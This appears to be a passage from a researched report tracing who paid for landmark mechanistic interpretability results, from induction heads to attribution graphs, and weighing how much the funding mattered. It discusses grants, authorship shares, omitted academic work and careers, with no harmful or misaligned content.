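Xuyang Ge and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai developed a similar approach in the same period. Ameisen and colleagues name these two projects as the closest to their own. Ameisen's team added the cross-layer design, error terms, a different way of simplifying the graphs, and better software for exploring them.

### Who paid for them?

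| Technique | Who paid | What it covered | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated circuit discovery | Redwood Research | Support through its REMIX programme | Stated in the paper |
| Automated circuit discovery | University College London, Cambridge and FAR AI | Probably some of four authors' time | Inferred from the employer |
| Automated circuit discovery | FAR AI, Conjecture and Hofvarpnir Studios | Computing | Stated in the paper |
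| Attribution patching | Anthropic | Nanda's time on the original project | Stated in the post |
| Sparse feature circuits | Open Philanthropy | Marks's postdoctoral post | Stated by the funder |
| Transcoders | AI Safety Support | Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski | Stated in the paper |
| Transcoders | Long-Term Future Fund | Dunefsky | Stated in the paper |
| Transcoders | US National Science Foundation | Chlenski's fellowship | Stated in the paper |
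| Transcoders | Yale University | Computing | Stated in the paper |
| The Fudan version | Fudan University | Probably the researchers' time | Inferred from the employer |

Conmy and colleagues write that their work would have been impossible without Redwood's "generous support", which could mean stipends, mentoring or both. Four of the five authors did part of the work at Redwood, including Arthur Conmy, who listed himself as independent. Redwood's money came mostly from Open Philanthropy.

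The link to sparse feature circuits is clearer. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $116,072 for a postdoctoral position for Marks in David Bau's laboratory, according to its grant page, *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The page doesn't mention sparse feature circuits, but Marks and Bau published the paper together six months later, and it fits the grant's purpose. Open Philanthropy had also given Northeastern $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on language models, and added $1,095,017 in 2024. Other authors worked at MIT and the Technion in Israel, so academic money probably contributed too.

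The transcoder paper has the most explicit funding statement of the group. Philanthropy and government both paid for the project, but the statement doesn't include amounts. Nanda, the third author, listed no affiliation or funding. He worked at Google DeepMind by then, but it is unclear whether the company paid for his time on the project.

Anthropic influenced this research without funding it. Dunefsky and colleagues credit two earlier groups, one of them at Anthropic, with proposing transcoders. They also thank Joshua Batson of Anthropic for a discussion that inspired them to investigate the idea. Batson was later the corresponding author of both 2025 papers. Researchers supported by grants and fellowships therefore took an idea that came partly from Anthropic and showed that it worked on models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Anthropic then applied it to a commercial model.

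### Anthropic's money in 2025

Neither of Anthropic's two papers names an outside funder. All 27 authors are listed under the company, and they thank the colleagues who trained the models and ran the computing cluster, and the security, recruiting and facilities teams. The conclusion that Anthropic paid for the work is an inference from employment, but about as strong as such an inference can be. One author, Hoagy Cunningham, came from the grant-funded group that worked on sparse autoencoders.

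The computing bill for Haiku is not public, but Ameisen and colleagues estimate how long it would take to train cross-layer transcoders for two of Google's free Gemma 2 models. Training would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor for the model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,844 hours for the one with 9 billion. At $3 an hour, that would cost roughly $630 and $11,500.

Haiku's largest transcoder had six times as many features as the one in the second estimate, and its training used more than five times as much text. If Haiku had the same number of layers and activations as the larger Gemma model, the training would have cost about 32 times as much, or roughly $370,000. This estimate is rough because Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's dimensions, and it leaves out failed runs and salaries. Still, it suggests that a well-funded outside group could have afforded the computing,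 though such a group could not have bought access to Haiku's activations.

Anthropic's main investors had changed since its first two rounds. Those rounds had raised $704 million by the end of 2022, most of it from Bankman-Fried and some of the rest from donors concerned about AI safety. In May 2023, the venture capital firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round that included Google. Later that year, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon had invested $4 billion by March 2024 and committed another $4 billion that November.

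Amazon's $8 billion alone was more than eleven times that earlier total. Anthropic probably paid some of it back to Amazon for computing, because Amazon was its main cloud provider. Another $3.5 billion, from a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, came too late to pay for much of the research, since Anthropic announced it on 3 March 2025 and published the papers on 27 March.

Anthropic was also earning money from customers by this time, but either way the result belongs under lab budget.

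### Open tools and outside tests

Outsiders can test the method only on models other than Haiku. To help them, Anthropic released free software on 29 May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The package, *circuit-tracer*, computes graphs for models that already have transcoders, and lets users change a feature and see the effect on the output. Users can also explore graphs on the website Neuronpedia.

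Participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme led the project with Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. Anthropic pays its fellows a stipend, so its money supported at least their part. It is less clear who paid for Decode Research's share.

Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen used the package to follow up the finding about planned rhymes. They counted a word as planned only if it was present inside the model before the model wrote it and affected what the model wrote. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that such planning appears as models grow. This supports the idea that planning is not unique to Haiku, and fits earlier studies that found no evidence of it in small models. But Ameisen was a lead author of Anthropic's method paper, so this was not a fully independent check.

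The start-up Goodfire tried circuit tracing on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Researchers already knew the circuit for this task, so they could check the graph against it. Venture capital funded Goodfire, but Anthropic had joined its $50 million funding round in April 2025, so the test was not fully independent.

Most other teams have adapted the method instead of testing Anthropic's findings. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a separate graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, used to check the steps. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to a Gemma model that processes images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators, but each graph explains only one feature at one position and one stage of the process,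 not a whole picture. These studies show that the technique works on other kinds of model, but not that its explanations are complete.

Two teams have tried to reduce the manual work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features automatically. *ADAG* (2026) describes a program that also writes the descriptions, and its experiments use the model's neurons instead of transcoder features. If neurons prove good enough, researchers could skip the most expensive part of the method. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders on the measures they used, though they expected neurons to give useful insights too.

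Researchers have also begun to address the problem of attention. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Florent Draye and others, who retrained a language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens. The model performed almost as well as before, and its attribution graphs became simpler. However, these graphs describe the retrained model, which may not work in quite the same way as the original.

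Barez and colleagues list only a few outside applications of cross-layer transcoders, and think one likely reason is that they are hard to train. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a free software library, is meant to make training them easier. Its funders are much more varied than those of Anthropic's papers, and include Germany's research ministry, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Canada's government, the province of Ontario and the corporate sponsors of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, helped provide other resources.

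## Would a different list of landmark results give a different answer?

There is no official list of interpretability's landmark results. The eight groups of results used here, from induction heads to attribution graphs, reflect how AI safety researchers tend to see the field. University researchers in computer vision or linguistics might choose quite different results, and that could change the answer because different results had different funders.

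### Who regards these results as landmarks?

The survey by Barez and colleagues supports most of the list. Their short history of the field includes induction heads, the indirect-object-identification circuit, the modular arithmetic work behind the explanation of grokking, and sparse autoencoders, and it cites Anthropic's method paper on attribution graphs. They discuss superposition, steering and representation engineering under separate headings.

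But Barez and colleagues wrote the survey to find out whether this kind of research makes AI safer, so it isn't an outsider's view. A safety organisation compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which is a little broader. It cites two academic results missing from the list, Network Dissection and causal abstraction, alongside several that are on it.

Barez and colleagues also trace the field to well before 2022. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that a network's neurons could come to represent recognisable features of concepts. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, later the main tool of representation engineering, to follow a small network's internal states as it read a sentence. Between 2016 and 2019, language researchers trained many probes to find out what information a network's activations contain. Barez and colleagues think much of this early work can count as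 part of the field's history, although language and vision researchers often treated their subjects as separate at the time.

Citation counts wouldn't settle which results matter most. Several of the eight first appeared as web articles or forum posts, some exist in more than one version, and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

The field's usual name, "mechanistic interpretability", is also ambiguous. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe four senses of the term. The narrow technical sense covers only research that makes causal claims about a network, and the broad technical sense covers any study of a network's internals. The narrow cultural sense refers to a community with close ties to AI safety, and the broad cultural sense refers to interpretability as a whole. The list of eight fits the narrow cultural sense best.

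### Five well-known results that the list leaves out

**Network Dissection** tested whether single units in image-recognition networks match things that people have words for. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used pictures in which every object, material and colour had a label. They marked the parts of each picture where a unit responded most strongly and compared them with the labelled areas:

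score = area in both regions ÷ area in either region

If a unit marks 100 pixels, a lamp covers 100, and 50 pixels overlap, the score is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. A unit that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector for that concept. The team then rotated one layer's activations at random, which keeps all the information but mixes the units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so in that layer single units were much easier to interpret than random directions.

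All five authors worked at MIT. They acknowledge the US National Science Foundation, a US defence fellowship, an MIT initiative, a joint research centre with Toyota, and awards from Google and Amazon. Facebook paid for one author's fellowship, and Nvidia donated hardware.

**Concept activation vectors** measure how much a concept affects a network's decisions. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested whether stripes help a network recognise zebras. They trained a simple classifier to separate the network's activations for striped things from those for random pictures, which gave them a direction for "striped". Their score was the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's confidence that the picture showed a zebra.

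"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" uses example pictures to find a direction in a network's activations that represents a concept. Any set of pictures produces some direction, so the researchers typically repeated the procedure 500 times and rejected concepts whose score didn't differ reliably from 0.5. They found that the concept "female" strongly influenced how a widely used network recognised aprons. The paper names no funder, but the researchers worked at Google, which probably paid.

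*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, traced a model's recall of facts mainly to MLP blocks in its middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. To test this, they changed weights in those blocks to insert false facts, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine.

After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the false fact a higher probability than the true one in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For related subjects, which should not have changed, it still gave the true fact the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that figure to 40.4%. The edits work in only one direction, so adding the fact that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle doesn't add the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

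The US defence research agency DARPA supported Meng and Bau. The Israel Science Foundation and the Azrieli Foundation supported Yonatan Belinkov, who had also worked on the method behind path patching. All three had an "AI Alignment grant" from Open Philanthropy, probably awarded in April 2022. Meng's team first posted the paper in February 2022, so that grant probably paid for later work on it rather than the original experiments.

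**The Othello study**, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), tested whether a model trained only on lists of moves forms an internal picture of the board. Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small transformer on Othello games without giving it the rules. They report that they could use probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations.

They then edited the activations to change one square and checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. It also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

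Li's team thought the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda and others later found a closely related linear representation, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025).

Harvard and Siebel fellowships supported two authors, and the National Science Foundation partly supported the work. Bau, another author, had funding from Open Philanthropy and from the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme, which had also supported the first analysis of grokking.

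**Causal abstraction** tests whether a network follows a particular step-by-step procedure. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The network might add x and y first, then add z. To test whether certain activations hold x + y, a researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces those activations with the ones it produces for 4, 5 and 6. If they do hold x + y, the answer should change from 6 to 12, because 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

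They applied the test to a version of BERT trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences, which it did with 88% accuracy. For a substantial share of the 1,000 examples tested, its internal states behaved like steps in a logical procedure. Probes detected the relevant information in almost all the locations examined, but swapping activations showed that the model used it in only a few.

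All four authors worked at Stanford, which probably paid part of the cost. Their acknowledgments name faculty research grants from Facebook and Google.

### How much do the shares move?

The table counts a result under each type of funding that a source confirms or that the authors' jobs make likely. It excludes earlier work that led to each result.

| Kind of money | The eight results | The five omitted results | All thirteen |
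|---|---|---|---|
| Lab budget | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Philanthropic grants | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Academic funds | 5 | 4 | 9 |

On the original list, each of the three kinds of money helped pay for the same number of results. With the five additions, academic funds helped pay for more than two-thirds of the results and lab budgets for fewer than half.

The evidence for academic funding also gets stronger. It rests mostly on where people worked for the original eight results, but the authors name particular academic grants or fellowships in three of the five additions.

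This count gives a professor's few hours of advice the same weight as a company's whole research budget. If we count only the main source of money for each result, the answer depends more on which results are on the list. Academic funds were not clearly the main source for any of the original eight results as a whole, but they probably were for Network Dissection and causal abstraction.

The table leaves out Facebook's and Google's grants to academics. These grants aren't lab budget, because the companies weren't paying their own staff. Strictly, they are philanthropy, but grouping them with grants from donors concerned about AI safety would hide a difference in who paid and why. Counting them as philanthropy would raise that category's total from seven to nine, the same as academic funds.

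The five results are also a skewed sample, since four came mainly from universities. Someone could just as well add Chris Olah's articles on visualising features, written at Google, and on circuits, written at OpenAI. Barez and colleagues credit these with laying the foundation of the modern field. With both added, lab budgets would have helped fund eight of fifteen results, just over half.

Some of the apparent difference between academic and safety-funded research comes from when the results were published. The papers for the three omitted results from 2017 to 2021 list no funding from donors concerned about AI safety, while both of the omitted papers from 2022 list Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgments. All eight results on the original list appeared in 2022 or later.

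The five would be hard to exclude on technical grounds, because all of them study a network's internals. In three (the editing of facts, the Othello study and causal abstraction), researchers changed something inside a network and measured the effect, so they meet even the narrow technical definition.

### Did safety researchers rediscover academic work?

Some researchers think the usual list gives safety-funded groups credit for other people's ideas. In a series of posts in 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT argued that interpretability researchers in the AI safety community were too isolated and had reinvented or renamed existing ideas. He had already co-written a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks with Tilman Räuker and others. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a similar split between a "mechanistic" community and an older one that studied language models.

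The omitted papers give this complaint some support. Bau and colleagues studied how far networks keep concepts apart, which they called "disentangled" representation, five years before Anthropic's paper on superposition. Kim and colleagues found directions for human concepts six years before representation engineering got its name. Geiger and colleagues swapped activations between inputs a year before Redwood did the same in its circuit research. Barez and colleagues go back further, comparing today's search for circuits with attempts in the 1990s to extract simple step-by-step machines from recurrent networks.

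But resemblance doesn't show that the later researchers were unaware of the earlier work or took credit for it. Anthropic's superposition paper cites academic forerunners, and Redwood's team described path patching as a generalisation of an academic method. "Rediscovery" is a fair word only when someone found an idea again without knowing about the earlier work. The complaint about new names for old ideas is easier to defend, because a student who searches for "superposition" may never find the papers on disentanglement.

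Defenders of the newer work reply that it had a different aim. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research into why a network made a particular decision from research into how it solves a whole class of problems. This separates the newer work from many older explanations of single images, but not from causal abstraction, because Geiger and colleagues also wanted to know what procedure a network follows and tested their answer by intervening on the network.

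A better reply is that the newer explanations were more ambitious, more detailed and closer to complete. Network Dissection labelled units without explaining how they work together. Geiger and colleagues looked for signs in the network of a procedure they had written, whereas Nanda's team recovered an algorithm that nobody had expected. Redwood's team tried to account for every attention head involved in a task, although their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests of completeness.

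Crediting whoever published an idea first would give more of the credit to the universities, government agencies and companies that paid for research before 2022. That rule isn't obviously wrong, but neither is crediting the most detailed explanation, which would let the original eight keep most of their credit.

The two communities have since grown closer. Casper, Bau and Geiger co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues, and Saphra co-wrote the survey by Barez and colleagues.

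### When philanthropy reached the universities

Funding also brought the communities together. Open Philanthropy has supported at least one author on each of the five omitted papers, mostly after the paper came out.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| David Bau, Northeastern University | April 2022 | Part of a joint total for 24 recipients |
| David Bau | November 2022 | $562,128 over two years |
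| Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, Harvard | January 2024 | $1,000,000 over two years |
| David Bau | 2024 | $1,095,017 over two years |
| Atticus Geiger's research group | September 2024 | $737,000 over two years |
| Christopher Potts, Stanford | Not given on the grant page | $743,500 |

The Harvard entry comes from Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*, which reproduces the funder's description. The other entries come from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. The grants add up to about $4.1 million, excluding the April 2022 award, which has no separate figure for Bau, and the smaller grant for Samuel Marks's position in Bau's laboratory.

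Open Philanthropy's grants to these researchers came too late to have paid for most of their best-known work, though someone who looked them up in a grants database today might conclude otherwise. Bau published Network Dissection five years before his first listed award, and Geiger's grant came three years after the paper on causal abstraction. Wattenberg and Viégas received theirs more than six years after the paper on concept activation vectors and more than a year after the Othello study, which they also co-wrote.

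Potts's grant is harder to match to a result because its page has no date. He co-wrote the causal abstraction paper, but he and his co-authors thank only Facebook and Google for funding, so there is no good reason to credit Open Philanthropy with that result.

Even a dated list of grants can change later, so checking only one version can miss grantees. Open Philanthropy's original list of April 2022 awards did not include Belinkov, although he acknowledged the grant in print. The current page on the Good Ventures site includes him and gives a total, updated in May 2025, that is about $2.1 million higher. It also omits four people who were on the original list, all of them without an institution.

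## Does knowing who paid show that the money mattered?

Even a complete grants database would show only who paid for a result, not whether the result depended on the money. Another donor might have paid instead, or another team might have found the same thing a month later. The table lists the payments behind the eight results. Its in-kind column leaves out models and software that anyone could download for free.

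| Result | Direct funder | In-kind support | Ultimate funder, where known | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Anthropic | None recorded | Early investors, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and perhaps Bankman-Fried | Inferred from the employer, with a supporting company statement |
| Superposition | Anthropic; probably Harvard for one author | None recorded | Early investors, including Bankman-Fried | Inferred from the employer |
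| Indirect-object-identification circuit | Redwood Research; probably Berkeley for part of one author's time | None recorded | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna; some Tallinn; part unknown | Inferred from the employer |
| Grokking | FTX Future Fund for the first version; probably Berkeley for two authors | Schelling Residency | Bankman-Fried's exchange; the rest unknown | Stated in the post; inferred for Berkeley |
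| Activation steering | Long-Term Future Fund; probably Harvard and Anthropic for the other versions | MATS mentoring | Partly Moskovitz and Tuna; partly Anthropic's investors | Stated by authors and funder; inferred for the others |
| Representation engineering | Center for AI Safety; probably several universities | Free computing for outside authors | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | Inferred from the employer; computing stated by the funder |
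| Sparse autoencoders | Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and AI Safety Support for one paper; Anthropic for the other | CoreWeave computing; OpenAI credits | Partly Moskovitz and Tuna; partly Anthropic's investors | Stated in the paper; inferred for Anthropic |
| Attribution graphs | Anthropic | None recorded | Amazon, Google, venture capital and customers | Inferred from the employer |

### Three ways to divide the credit

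Turning these entries into shares requires a rule, and the choice of rule changes the answer.

The simplest way to assign credit is by the organisations that authors list. The eight results have eleven main papers, counting Anthropic's two on attribution graphs as one. Anthropic's staff hold 95 of their 146 author places, or 65%. That share is high partly because Anthropic's author lists are long. Its induction-heads paper has 26 authors, while Redwood's circuit paper has five. If each result counts equally, and its papers and authors share the credit equally, Anthropic's share falls to 45%. Universities get 20%, and the remaining 35% goes to nonprofits, training programmes and people with no employer.

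This rule also assumes that the institution an author lists is the one that paid them. The representation engineering paper has 21 authors. If those who list both the Center for AI Safety and a university count half for each, universities get 11 authors and the centre nine, although grants to the centre are the best-documented funding for the paper.

A stricter rule counts only grants that an author or a funder has tied to particular authors. Companies get no credit under this rule, because their employees have no grant to acknowledge. Universities get almost none, because the evidence for their share comes mostly from where people worked. The main donations to Redwood and the Center for AI Safety don't count either, because they were for general support. Philanthropy gets nearly all the credit this rule assigns, but for only three results: grokking, steering and sparse autoencoders.

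Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn, or Bankman-Fried were the ultimate source of some of the money behind seven of the eight results. The exception is attribution graphs, because by then other investors had put far more into Anthropic. If we count only these four people's donations, and not their investments in Anthropic, the number drops from seven to five.

Some of these donors are easy to miss because they gave through intermediaries. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) report in *July 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's grants in that round totaled $982,469.

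### Two papers in numbers

The paper on sparse autoencoders by Cunningham and colleagues and the paper on grokking by Nanda and colleagues each have five authors, so each author counts for 20%.

| Rule | Cunningham and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Listed employer | EleutherAI 40%, Apollo Research 20%, MATS 10%, Bristol AI Safety Centre 10%, none 20% | Berkeley 40%, none 60% |
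| Stated grants | Philanthropy 60%, unassigned 40% | Unassigned 100%; with the forum post, philanthropy 20–40% |
| Ultimate funder | Moskovitz and Tuna about 29%, others or unknown 71% | FTX 20–40%, unknown 60–80% |

EleutherAI gets the largest share of the autoencoder paper under the first rule, because three authors list it. But the acknowledgments mention it only as the recipient of CoreWeave's computing for the project, and the money for people's time came from elsewhere. Three of the five authors (60%), Riggs, Huben and Cunningham, had stated philanthropic support. If donors also paid for Sharkey's time through Apollo, the share rises to 80%. Cunningham, Riggs and Ewart were equal lead authors, and the first two had stated support.

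The 29% for Moskovitz and Tuna is Huben's 20%, which came from Open Philanthropy, plus 45% of Riggs's 20%. The 45% is Open Philanthropy's share of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, which is assumed to have stayed the same. The source of AI Safety Support's money is less clear. *ftx grants*, a copy of the FTX Future Fund's public list, shows a $200,000 grant to it in 2022, but nothing connects that grant to Cunningham's work a year later.

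The forum post shows that Nanda didn't pay for all of his own time on the grokking paper, so reading "independent" as "self-funded" would overstate the share that researchers paid themselves, putting it at 60%. FTX's share is 20% if its grant covered only Nanda and 40% if it also covered Lieberum.

Equal shares also understate Nanda's role, since he was the main researcher. If he gets half the credit and the other four split the rest equally, FTX's share becomes 50–62.5% and Berkeley's falls to 25%. This still assumes that the grant covered all of Nanda's time on the paper, which is doubtful.

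The ranking of companies, donors and universities depends on which rule is used, but two conclusions hold under every rule. No philanthropic grant is recorded for Anthropic's papers on induction heads, superposition or attribution graphs. Donors, or organisations that depend on them, helped pay for activation addition and for the autoencoder paper by Cunningham's group.

### From payment to importance

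To show that a funder was important to interpretability, someone would have to establish three things:

1. The funder paid for a result.
2. Without that money, the result would have come much later or not at all.
3. The result mattered to later progress.

The table shows only who paid. If the Long-Term Future Fund had turned down Turner's team and another donor had paid instead, one cell of the table would be different, but the research might have been the same.

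A project can need a grant even when the grantmaker is easy to replace. Riggs needed an income to work on sparse autoencoders, but it didn't have to come from the Long-Term Future Fund.

Whether a result mattered is a separate question, and the answer varies by result. In his review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda calls the work a major success at drawing people into the field, but thinks it plausible that AI safety should put somewhat less of its effort into this kind of research.

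In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now prefers work it can test on current models. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. This is only one case, but it suggests that some of the cheapest research on the list has been among the most useful.

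Results can also matter in ways their funders would not want. Nanda told AXRP that induction heads may have inspired S4, a network design meant to compete with the transformer. He didn't know whether S4 was any good, but he thought the most likely way for his research to do harm was by helping developers build more powerful AI.

### Would the results have come anyway?

Harvard's steering paper came out a month after the first post on activation addition, and the two main autoencoder papers appeared within weeks of each other. When two teams finish that close together, the result probably didn't depend on either one.

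Even so, the money for either team can make a difference. Suppose two teams each have a 50% chance of finding a result within a year, independently of each other. The chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, compared with 50% for one team alone, so paying for the second team raises the chance by 25 percentage points.

But the two autoencoder teams were not independent. Bricken and colleagues describe the Cunningham group's work as a "parallel investigation" prompted by Anthropic's earlier paper on superposition, and they thank four of that group's five authors for comments on their own paper. Cunningham's group thanks Adam Jermyn, one of the core contributors to Anthropic's paper, for feedback on earlier drafts. The fact that the teams finished close together is therefore weak evidence of what either would have done alone. It is better evidence for the influence of the superposition paper,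 which led several groups with different funders to work on the same problem.

People who trained together can also reach the same idea later under different funders. When Li's team concluded that the Othello model represented the board in a nonlinear way, Chris Olah at Anthropic suggested that they might be looking for the wrong features. Nanda, who had left Anthropic by then, independently reached the same view. He explains in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues that the model tracks whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Once he looked for that, a linear probe could recover the board state. Olah had been Nanda's mentor, so their agreement isn't good evidence that a researcher with different training would have had the same idea.

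Replications are even weaker evidence. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI found the superposition results "surprisingly easy to replicate". Nanda trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and found that the main results of Bricken and colleagues held up. These replications show that other teams had the skills and computing power, but following a published method is much easier than inventing it. Redwood's researchers, who took the analysis of superposition further, wrote that Anthropic's work had inspired theirs.

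FTX's collapse in November 2022 is a rough test of whether one funder could replace another. FTX had been the Center for AI Safety's main funder that year. Open Philanthropy awarded the centre a large grant in the month of the collapse, and the representation engineering paper came out less than a year later. Nanda and his co-authors also finished the conference version of the grokking paper after the collapse.

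In both cases, the research outlasted its funder. But projects that ended when FTX did could not become landmarks, so looking only at landmarks makes funders seem easier to replace than they were.

### Who trained whom?

Researchers often moved between funders, taking skills that one had paid for to another.

Neel Nanda learned interpretability research under Olah at Anthropic. He then worked independently, with support from FTX and Open Philanthropy, before joining DeepMind in early 2023. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had expected to be an individual researcher there. The team's lead stepped down a few months later, and Nanda took over. Anthropic's mentoring therefore helped a donor-supported project and later a competitor.

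Nanda credits that mentoring with making the grokking analysis possible. He has since become a grantmaker. Manifund's page *Neel Nanda* shows him directing donations, including $19,200 for a project at MATS, while he leads the DeepMind team.

Arthur Conmy worked on the indirect-object-identification circuit at Redwood. According to the page *Arthur Conmy* from ARM Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund's sister fund, he received $52,000 in July 2023 to work with Nanda for six months. When he applied, he was investigating why that circuit contains heads that lower the score of the right name. A donor therefore paid for Conmy's time while Nanda, a Google employee, mentored him. Conmy was at DeepMind by the time Sharkey and colleagues published their review in 2025.

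**Adam Jermyn** came to interpretability from astrophysics. The Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn* records that he had a doctorate from Cambridge and studied the evolution of stars at the foundation's Flatiron Institute from 2019 to 2022. He then became an independent AI researcher, replicated the superposition results with colleagues, and had joined Anthropic by October 2023. A university and a science foundation had paid for his general research training, so neither Anthropic nor AI safety donors can take credit for most of it. It is unknown who supported him between leaving Flatiron and joining Anthropic.

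Hoagy Cunningham joined Anthropic after the MATS programme and the autoencoder paper, and co-wrote the papers on attribution graphs there. His is the clearest case of a company benefiting from a researcher whose early work donors had supported. MATS "greatly helped" him, according to the acknowledgments, but that doesn't show he would have left the field without it.

Alex Tamkin is a smaller example. He held an Open Philanthropy fellowship, and Open Philanthropy also gave the nonprofit FAR AI $50,000 to collaborate with him on interpretability research. He later joined Anthropic and is an author of its 2023 autoencoder paper, though the paper credits him only with support such as labelling features and commenting on drafts.

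These careers suggest that donors often paid for an early, inexpensive stage of someone's work and a company hired the person afterwards, though Nanda's career went in the opposite order. But all five people did well, and estimating how much difference the support made would require a list of everyone who received similar support, including those who left.

### Was philanthropy decisive?

The case that philanthropy mattered is strongest for people who had no employer paying them to do this research. The Long-Term Future Fund backed Turner despite Habryka's doubts about his research direction, and Riggs, Huben and Cunningham took up sparse autoencoders while Conjecture's results on a real language model were still inconclusive. A company looking for a safe investment might well have waited before funding either project.

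Donors have also made longer commitments. Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose to do interpretability research and hire others. That is about $660,000 a year, enough for a small team.

Jesse Richardson of Manifund writes in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that the first funding for Timaeus, a group that studies how networks develop during training, accelerated its research "by months". He calls his opinions low-confidence, and Manifund was looking for donors to the programme that made the grant. This research is also not among the eight results. Even if he is right, bringing research forward by a few months is much less than making it possible.

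The best argument that companies would have reached the same results anyway comes from Anthropic's account of its own research. After the superposition paper, the team considered training models without superposition, so that each neuron might stand for one thing. They even trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, but a single neuron still responded to unrelated things.

Bricken and colleagues explain why with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model gets A right but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time:

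average loss = ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens:

average loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. This result gave Anthropic a reason to look for features with a separate dictionary, regardless of what outside groups were doing. The team had already named dictionary learning as a possible solution in the superposition paper. Sharkey himself guessed that Conjecture's report had saved a few months at most.

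There is a good case that universities could have developed steering without the companies, because Harvard produced an independent version. The case is weaker for sparse autoencoders on the largest models, which only the companies could study.

For steering and sparse autoencoders, then, philanthropy probably brought the results forward by weeks or months. Donors may have made a larger difference to the indirect-object-identification circuit. Its basic method came from academic research, but no other team is known to have been close to an equally detailed explanation of a language model's behaviour. Of the philanthropic money on the list, the general support that Open Philanthropy and Tallinn gave Redwood is the most likely to have been decisive, though nobody has estimated how long the result would have taken without it.
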